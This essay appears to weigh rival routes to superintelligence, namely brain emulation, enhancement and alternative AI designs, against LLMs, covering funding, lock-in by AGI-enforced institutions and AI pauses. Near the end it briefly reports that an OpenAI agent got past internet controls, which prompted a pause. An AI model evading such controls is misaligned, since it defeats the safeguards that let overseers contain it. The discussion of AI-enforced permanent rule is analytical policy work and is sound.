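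Different organisations control the resources that other routes need. Neuroscientists need microscopes and tissue, chip designers need a factory, and implant makers need surgeons, volunteers and regulators' permission. If AI labour became abundant, facilities such as laboratories and chip factories would become more valuable, because many more good experiments would need them. Their owners could then help a rival route advance, but they might instead serve whichever customer paid most, which could be an AI company.

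Access to AI labour is also unequal. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, so other researchers had to use weaker ones. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's public prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. An outsider who matched the median on 250 working days a year would pay $600,000, more than most university researchers could afford. Smaller amounts can still be useful, and prices for a given level of ability have tended to fall quickly.

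An AI company may spend some of this labour on another route. Google already gives neuroscientists tools for tracing neurons. But a company that believes its own route will soon succeed has a strong reason to put its best agents and most of its chips into that route first, particularly if competitors are doing the same. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) similarly argues that control over the conditions of software production becomes strategically more important as AI does more of the work.

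### What would happen to the other routes after superintelligence?

If the leading route produced a superintelligence, it would pre-empt the others, but that could mean three quite different things.

The superintelligence might complete the routes it pre-empted. It could design better microscopes, work out how synapses change or find safer ways to edit genes. One estimate mentioned earlier put human brain emulation 7 to 20 months after AGI, on very optimistic assumptions about equipment. Embryo selection would speed up less, because the children would still have to grow up. In that case, pre-emption would have sped up some routes, including ones that might never have succeeded on their own.

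If AI can do research, people might stop pursuing the other routes because they no longer need them. An investor who wanted the cheapest source of scientific ideas would have little use for an emulation that cost far more to run than an AI. But this depends on what people want from each route. A patient would still want a brain implant that restored speech. Someone who wanted to preserve her own mind, or to understand what the AI was doing, might want emulation or enhancement more than before.

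Finally, whoever controlled the superintelligence might forbid the other routes, perhaps because they feared that a rival AI design would be unsafe, or that enhanced people or emulations would challenge their power. A ban on rival AI designs would be easier to enforce if those designs needed large data centres, which are hard to hide. A ban on embryo selection would be harder to enforce because it would have to cover many small clinics, although AI surveillance could help.

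A small lead could be enough for any of these if AI progress became very fast. If progress stayed gradual, or several companies reached the goal at about the same time, perhaps nobody would have the power to impose a ban. Public opposition could also slow the leading route before it got that far. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

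### How long could the outcome last?

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill looks for events that could easily have gone differently, and whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change how good the future is. He does not rely on the term "lock-in", because it suggests that people are unable to change course. Rulers with advanced AI might be able to change their society at any time but never want to.

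MacAskill's main mechanism is an institution run by AGI. A dominant government could train an AGI to understand a constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. The government would give the AGI control of the police and army, or require all military and police AIs to obey it. It would also store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. He writes about values and laws in general, but such a constitution could ban rival routes to superintelligence.

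No regime has ever lasted very long, but MacAskill argues that this doesn't rule out permanent lock-in. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles. Regimes change because rulers die, their children disagree with them, new technology upsets the balance of power, and outsiders invade. Advanced technology could remove each of these causes, and several of the technologies he has in mind would come from the other routes to advanced intelligence. A ruler could live on as an emulation, parents could choose their children's preferences, and people could alter their own brains so that they never change their minds. A superintelligence that completed the other routes might therefore help its controllers stay in power.

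Those controllers would not need permanent control at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure 10 years in power, uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government can last indefinitely only if its risk of losing power falls quickly enough from one period to the next. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves each time, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the chance of surviving seven periods, or 1,270 years, is 48%, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. Even so, a ban on a technology would matter a great deal if it lasted several centuries.

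In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the paper, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three. A reader of the summary replied that several immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight or compete, and the outcome would then be no more settled than the course of evolution. The paper partly answers this by suggesting that rivals could sign treaties enforced by AGI, or that defence might become so much easier than attack that each rival kept what it had. Neither is certain, and MacAskill acknowledges that throughout history new weapons have eventually overcome strong defences.

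The mechanism also assumes that engineers can give an AGI a fixed goal and verify that the AGI keeps it. If they can't do both, an AGI might still impose a lasting outcome, but not the one its makers chose. Comparing later versions with the original helps only if the original was right, and a constitution written today would leave many future cases unclear.

Even if MacAskill is right about persistence, the order in which the routes succeed may matter less than who controls the first success. He expects that a civilisation that lasts long enough will approach technological maturity, the point at which it has invented nearly everything it ever will. Its scientists would then know how to emulate a brain or enhance a child, whichever route had come first. But whether anyone was allowed to do so could still differ permanently, depending on which people or AI systems were in charge when the leading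 route succeeded.

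## Should anyone pay to keep other routes open?

Someone should probably pay to keep several small rival programmes running in case the leading route stalls. The case for spending large sums to make another route succeed first is weaker. It mostly concerns brain emulation, because some researchers think a superintelligence that began as a human mind would be safer than one built from scratch.

### Would emulation be the safer route?

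*Superintelligence 27*, another part of the study guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his arguments for and against emulation. People have long experience with human minds, so they might find an emulation easier to predict than an AI. But that experience would help less once someone had modified the emulation, and engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand. An emulation might also inherit human values. However, copying a person's values could take a more exact model than copying her skill at a job, and humans often behave badly.

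The change might also be slower if emulations were faster and more numerous than people but not much cleverer. People would then have more time to react, but several powers would be more likely to end up competing, which Bostrom thought was bad.

If brain emulation came first, AI would still arrive later, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to advanced AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that emulation carries a 5% risk. If the later AI risk stayed at 20%, the total risk would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%, which is worse than going straight to AI. With these numbers, emulation first is safer only if it cuts the later AI risk to below about 16%.

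Bostrom thought emulations might make the later arrival of AI easier to manage. AI would be less of a shock in a world already full of fast emulations, and minds closer to the AI's level would find it easier to control. But he thought the overall effect of having two transitions, first to emulations and then to AI, was unclear.

Eth (2017) argues in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that emulation should come first. Society could copy people known for their intelligence and ethics, psychologists could screen the copies, and the copies could then work on AI safety. A rogue emulation would also be easier to stop, since billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world. Eth adds that if a team of fast, able emulations could not build AI safely, ordinary people would be even less likely to.

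The argument depends heavily on how fast emulations would run. Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that they might think about 1,000 times as fast as people. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder estimates that current hardware would limit them to about five times human speed, and that an hour of their work would cost 40 times as much as a skilled employee's. A government that wanted more safety research could hire more researchers instead. Djbinder also doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI, because researchers can inspect the internal states of LLMs more easily and will have put far more effort into testing them.

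Eth himself also warns that if companies copied whoever earned them the most money, profit would outweigh ethics in that choice, and competition might tempt firms to skip precautions when they built AI.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude more narrowly that emulation is probably safer the sooner it happens, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The AI boom is reducing that advantage. Djbinder uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough for about 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else, and 100 million a year later, enough for 5,000. If emulation arrives decades from now, the first successful scan could lead almost at once to a very large number of copies.

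Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense if one expected it to arrive at about the same time as AI, which few people now do. In his 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he suggested that the most attractive path might be to enhance human biology and institutions before pursuing emulation or AI, even though cleverer people would then develop AI sooner. That path now looks too slow.

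### Could work on emulation produce a more dangerous AI?

Money spent on emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which only borrows ideas from the brain. Bostrom expected this outcome and thought it undesirable. He compared building such an AI to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers, because programmers could succeed without understanding what they had built. The AI would be as messy as a brain but might not have a person's compassion.

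Extending the invented numbers to this case, if emulations halved the later risk from AI to 10%, the emulation-first order would carry a total risk of 14.5%. If neuromorphic AI carried a risk of 40%, a push that displaced ordinary AI would do more harm than good once its chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead of emulation exceeded about 22%.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a finished emulation would be a great help, but that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad because it would mostly make AI more capable. It also argues that partial success is far more likely than a finished emulation. The percentages are illustrative, and the argument assumes that AI developers can use what neuroscientists find along the way.

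Randal Koene, who chairs the Carboncopies Foundation, and Anders Sandberg both want emulation to happen, but Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019) reports that they think it might not help AI much. Someone building an emulation has to reproduce what neurons do at a low level, and can in principle succeed without learning why the result is intelligent. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a meeting of some thirty researchers, notes that there was no consensus on whether emulation would help AI.

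Eth suggests choosing the research more carefully. He recommends nanoscale neural probes, sensors small enough to study what happens inside synapses in a living brain. He thinks emulation needs them and neuromorphic AI might not, so faster progress on probes would favour emulation. The probes would speed up both, but if the two were due at about the same time, a small advantage could change which came first. Ordinary AI is now so far ahead of both that this advantage would probably change nothing. Emulation might also not need the probes if software learns to infer a neuron's behaviour from dead tissue.

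Djbinder estimates how much an extra $100 million for emulation would speed up AI:

neuroscience's contribution to AI progress × the money's share of relevant neuroscience spending

The first term is about 3%. According to the memo, neuroscience played a direct role in only two of the 20 major deep learning innovations it lists, the latest from 1989, and no meaningful role in 13. The second term is about 7%, since relevant research receives $1–2 billion a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, or a little under a day, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days.

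The memo's spending figures are inconsistent. Elsewhere it puts the figure at $2–4 billion, and it gives $0.5 billion for basic neuroscience as a whole. Using $0.5 billion would raise the estimate to about two days, and using $4 billion would lower it to a quarter of a day. The estimate could be further off if emulation research is unusually useful to AI, as its critics believe. If it were ten times as useful as other neuroscience, the estimate would be about eight days.

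An average of one day can also hide a small chance of a much larger effect, since a 1 in 2,300 chance of bringing AI forward by five years gives the same average. The estimate also does not cover Bostrom's main concern, which was the kind of AI that would result. Even so, the estimate is good evidence against a modest emulation programme noticeably hastening AI.

### Why companies spend too little on rivals

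Even someone who doesn't care about the order might want an alternative in case LLMs stall. Private companies have weak reasons to provide one, because much of the benefit would go to others.

Suppose two laboratories are competing for a prize worth 100, which they split if both succeed. Route A has a 50% chance of working and route B an independent 20% chance. If a route works, every laboratory on it succeeds. With both on A, the chance that anyone succeeds is 50%, and each laboratory can expect 25. If one moves to B, the chance of success rises to 60%, but the laboratory that moved can expect only 15. Its competitor, which now shares the prize only if both routes work, can expect 45. Neither will move unless someone pays it at least 10.

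The economist Daron Acemoglu described a related problem in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011). A company that pays to develop an alternative before anyone needs it may receive little of the profit, because a competitor may have built on its work and taken the market by the time demand arrives.

Duplicating effort on the leading route can be useful. If the two laboratories on A had independent 50% chances because they were trying different ideas, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, compared with 60% if they split up. Working on other routes is therefore most valuable when everyone on the leading route would fail for the same reason. LLM companies all use the transformer, similar chips and much of the same training data, so a shared obstacle is quite possible, though they also try many different training methods.

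A hedge also has to remain viable when something stops the leading route. A new AI design would help if LLMs stopped improving, but not if there were a shortage of the chips that both need. If governments banned powerful AI of every kind, only the biological routes would be left.

Suppose a $1 billion programme, funded as a hedge, would bring a rival forward by two years if LLMs stalled. If there is a 20% chance of a stall and a 30% chance that the rival works, the programme brings the technology forward by an average of 0.2 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.12 years. It pays for itself if having the technology a year earlier is worth more than about $8.3 billion. That is less than 0.01% of the world's annual output, so the programme could be a bargain even at much worse odds.

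The calculation assumes that reaching advanced intelligence sooner is better. Anyone who thinks it would be dangerous by any route might welcome a stall and see a working alternative as a drawback. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations that study existential risk, nevertheless told the Carboncopies workshop that having more options is almost always better than having fewer. This is a more persuasive argument for research that makes a later choice possible than for a race to finish an alternative.

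Spreading money over every idea would leave each with too little. A group at the Foresight workshop suggested testing many brain-interface projects in parallel and gradually concentrating on the best, using an "upper confidence bound" rule. In a common version, a funder scores each project as follows and backs the highest scorer:

average result so far + √(2 ln N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of trials across all projects and n is the number for the project being scored. After 100 trials, a project that has averaged 0.6 over 50 trials scores 1.03, while one that has averaged 0.3 over five trials scores 1.66. The funder tries the second project again because she knows so little about it. Under this rule she keeps returning to neglected projects, whereas Cowan's planner can abandon a good technology for ever. The rule suits cheap experiments with quick results, but a human emulation programme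 costing billions would not give a funder a hundred trials.

### How much time does early money buy?

Djbinder thinks emulation could reduce AI risk only if governments paused AI long enough for researchers to finish emulation. In the memo, Djbinder therefore asks how much spending $100 million now would improve the chance of finishing in time.

It assumes that emulation takes 12 months once AGI exists, and that the extra $100 million shortens this by 0.3 months, or about nine days. The reduction is small because AGI would redo most of today's work. If AGI were ten years away, for example, the whole emulation field might spend $600 million in the meantime and shorten emulation by two months. The extra $100 million would account for about 15% of that reduction.

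Let h be the chance per month that the pause collapses, T the number of months that emulation takes and Δ the number of months saved. Saving time helps only if the pause would have ended just before the work was complete. The extra chance of success is approximately:

Δ × h × e^(−hT)

The last term is the chance that the pause survives for T months. The gain is small if h is very small, because the pause will probably last anyway, and if h is large, because the pause will probably end long before emulation is ready. The gain is greatest when h = 1/T, which here means an average pause of 12 months. It then equals Δ ÷ (eT), or 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), which is about 0.9 percentage points and raises the chance of finishing in time from 36.8% to 37.7%.

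Since only the ratio of Δ to T matters, the maximum doubles if emulation takes six months and halves if it takes 24 months. The bigger uncertainty is how much time early funding would save. If it made one three-month batch of synapse experiments unnecessary, the chance of finishing in time would rise from 37% to 47%. Djbinder thinks such work can't usefully start now because it needs near-AGI help, but hardly anyone has tried.

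The constant rate of collapse is also doubtful. Governments might agree to review a pause after a year, and many pauses would then end at about that time. If 30% ended during the twelfth month, spread evenly over it, finishing 0.3 months early would add 9 percentage points. The 0.9-point maximum therefore applies only if pauses are equally likely to end at any time.

The 12-month figure depends on AI powerful enough to do almost all the non-physical work. If a pause began before such AI existed, emulation would be perhaps 20 years away. Even if early funding then saved a year, the gain would be at most about 1.8 points, and only for a pause that lasted 20 years on average.

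To value the investment, djbinder lowers the gain to a more typical 0.3 percentage points. He then assumes a 10% chance that emulation would be useful in principle, a 10% chance that the necessary pause would be politically possible, and a 10-percentage-point cut in existential risk if emulations arrive in time. Multiplying these gives a three-in-a-million reduction in existential risk for $100 million.

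Djbinder judges that this is probably not cost-effective. But if the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, it would prevent about 25,000 deaths in expectation at roughly $4,000 each, which is close to what GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates for its top health charities. The verdict therefore depends on whether the same money could reduce AI risk more if spent elsewhere. The estimate multiplies several guesses, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

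Small grants are better value by the memo's own estimates. It estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months and $1 billion would save 0.5 months, so a hundred times as much money saves only a little over three times as much time.

### Which tools help which routes?

Public research grants can fund any route, including those with no customers. They are most useful for bottlenecks that only direct spending can remove, such as the need for microscopes that can image brains. Several public programmes already pay for such work or for equipment that rival routes could use.

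| Programme | Announced budget | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| BRAIN CONNECTS, United States | $150 million over five years from 2023 | Better ways to map mammal brains |
| ARIA's Scaling Compute, United Kingdom | £42 million | Cheaper kinds of AI hardware |
| ARIA's Precisely Interfacing with the Human Brain, United Kingdom | £69 million | New devices for reading and altering brain activity |
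| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | £225 million | A shared supercomputer with 5,448 AI chips |

Public funding can shrink quickly. Annual funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the American programme that includes BRAIN CONNECTS, fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. The failure of a large project can also hurt a whole field. The Foresight report says that the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the brain, damaged the credibility of emulation research. It adds that academic funders prefer short-term goals, whereas emulation looks more like a very expensive engineering project. The workshop's awards were $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, but one of the proposals, to upload a mouse, would have cost about $10 million.

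Shared computing helps AI designs that run on ordinary AI chips, but not clockless chips or embryo selection. If Isambard-AI's chips achieved the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, the whole machine could finish a training run of 10^24 operations in about five days. A run of 6 × 10^26 operations, the size at which the hypothetical rival design caught up with the incumbent, would take almost nine years. Shared computing is therefore good for showing that a design improves with scale, but not for overtaking the incumbent.

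Bostrom warns that more computing power lets people build AI by brute force with less understanding, and makes it easier for small teams that may care less about safety to compete. Cheaper AI hardware could also strengthen the leading route, because new chips that multiply matrices efficiently would run transformers too.

Open standards are cheap and can lower switching costs. A common way to write software for different chips would let a researcher move a new design between them without rewriting it. But standards that cover only the operations transformers use would mainly create competition among chip makers. For brain emulation, Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open methods and software, provided owners can keep their computers secure. If thieves could easily steal computing power, openness might make emulation more dangerous.

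Prizes suit problems with a clear test of success. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation paid $80,000 to a team that had preserved a pig's brain so well that its synapses were visible under an electron microscope. But a prize is paid only after the work is done, so entrants need other funding first. A prize for general ability may also go to the leading route, as LLMs' recent scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI games suggest. A sponsor who wants to keep a rival route open has to reward a step that only that route needs.

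### Would slowing AI give rivals time?

AI companies paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning that summer and a delay of its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent had got past internet controls.

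These pauses were meant to fix safety problems. They lasted only several weeks, which gave little useful time to rival routes such as emulation, which may need decades. The companies also kept their staff and chips, so the pauses freed few resources for anyone else, and Anthropic continued to finish new models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called for coordination within the industry and between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies should pace their work. But later that month, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, so a long global pause looked unlikely even with support from the heads of two leading laboratories.

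Eth argued in 2017 for speeding up safer technologies instead of slowing dangerous ones, because few people work on the safer ones and each newcomer therefore makes more difference. Eth also expected attempts to slow AI to provoke opposition and leave the field to less careful developers. Amodei's call shows that opposition within the industry is weaker than Eth expected, but a slowdown would still leave the field to less careful developers unless nearly everyone took part.

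A pause could even hurt a rival AI design. Suppose governments banned training runs above 10^26 operations. At that size, the hypothetical rival with the steeper curve still has 4% more excess error than the incumbent, so the ban would stop it just before it caught up.

A pause in AI development could deprive emulation of tools it needs. In the earlier example of a 30-year route, a tenfold speed-up on 80% of the work cut the time to 8.4 years. If a pause froze the tools at a twofold speed-up, the route would take 18 years, so the pause would have to delay the leading route by almost ten years just to make up for the lost help. A narrower pause, covering general-purpose models but not specialised tools such as those that trace neurons, would give emulation more time while slowing its progress less.
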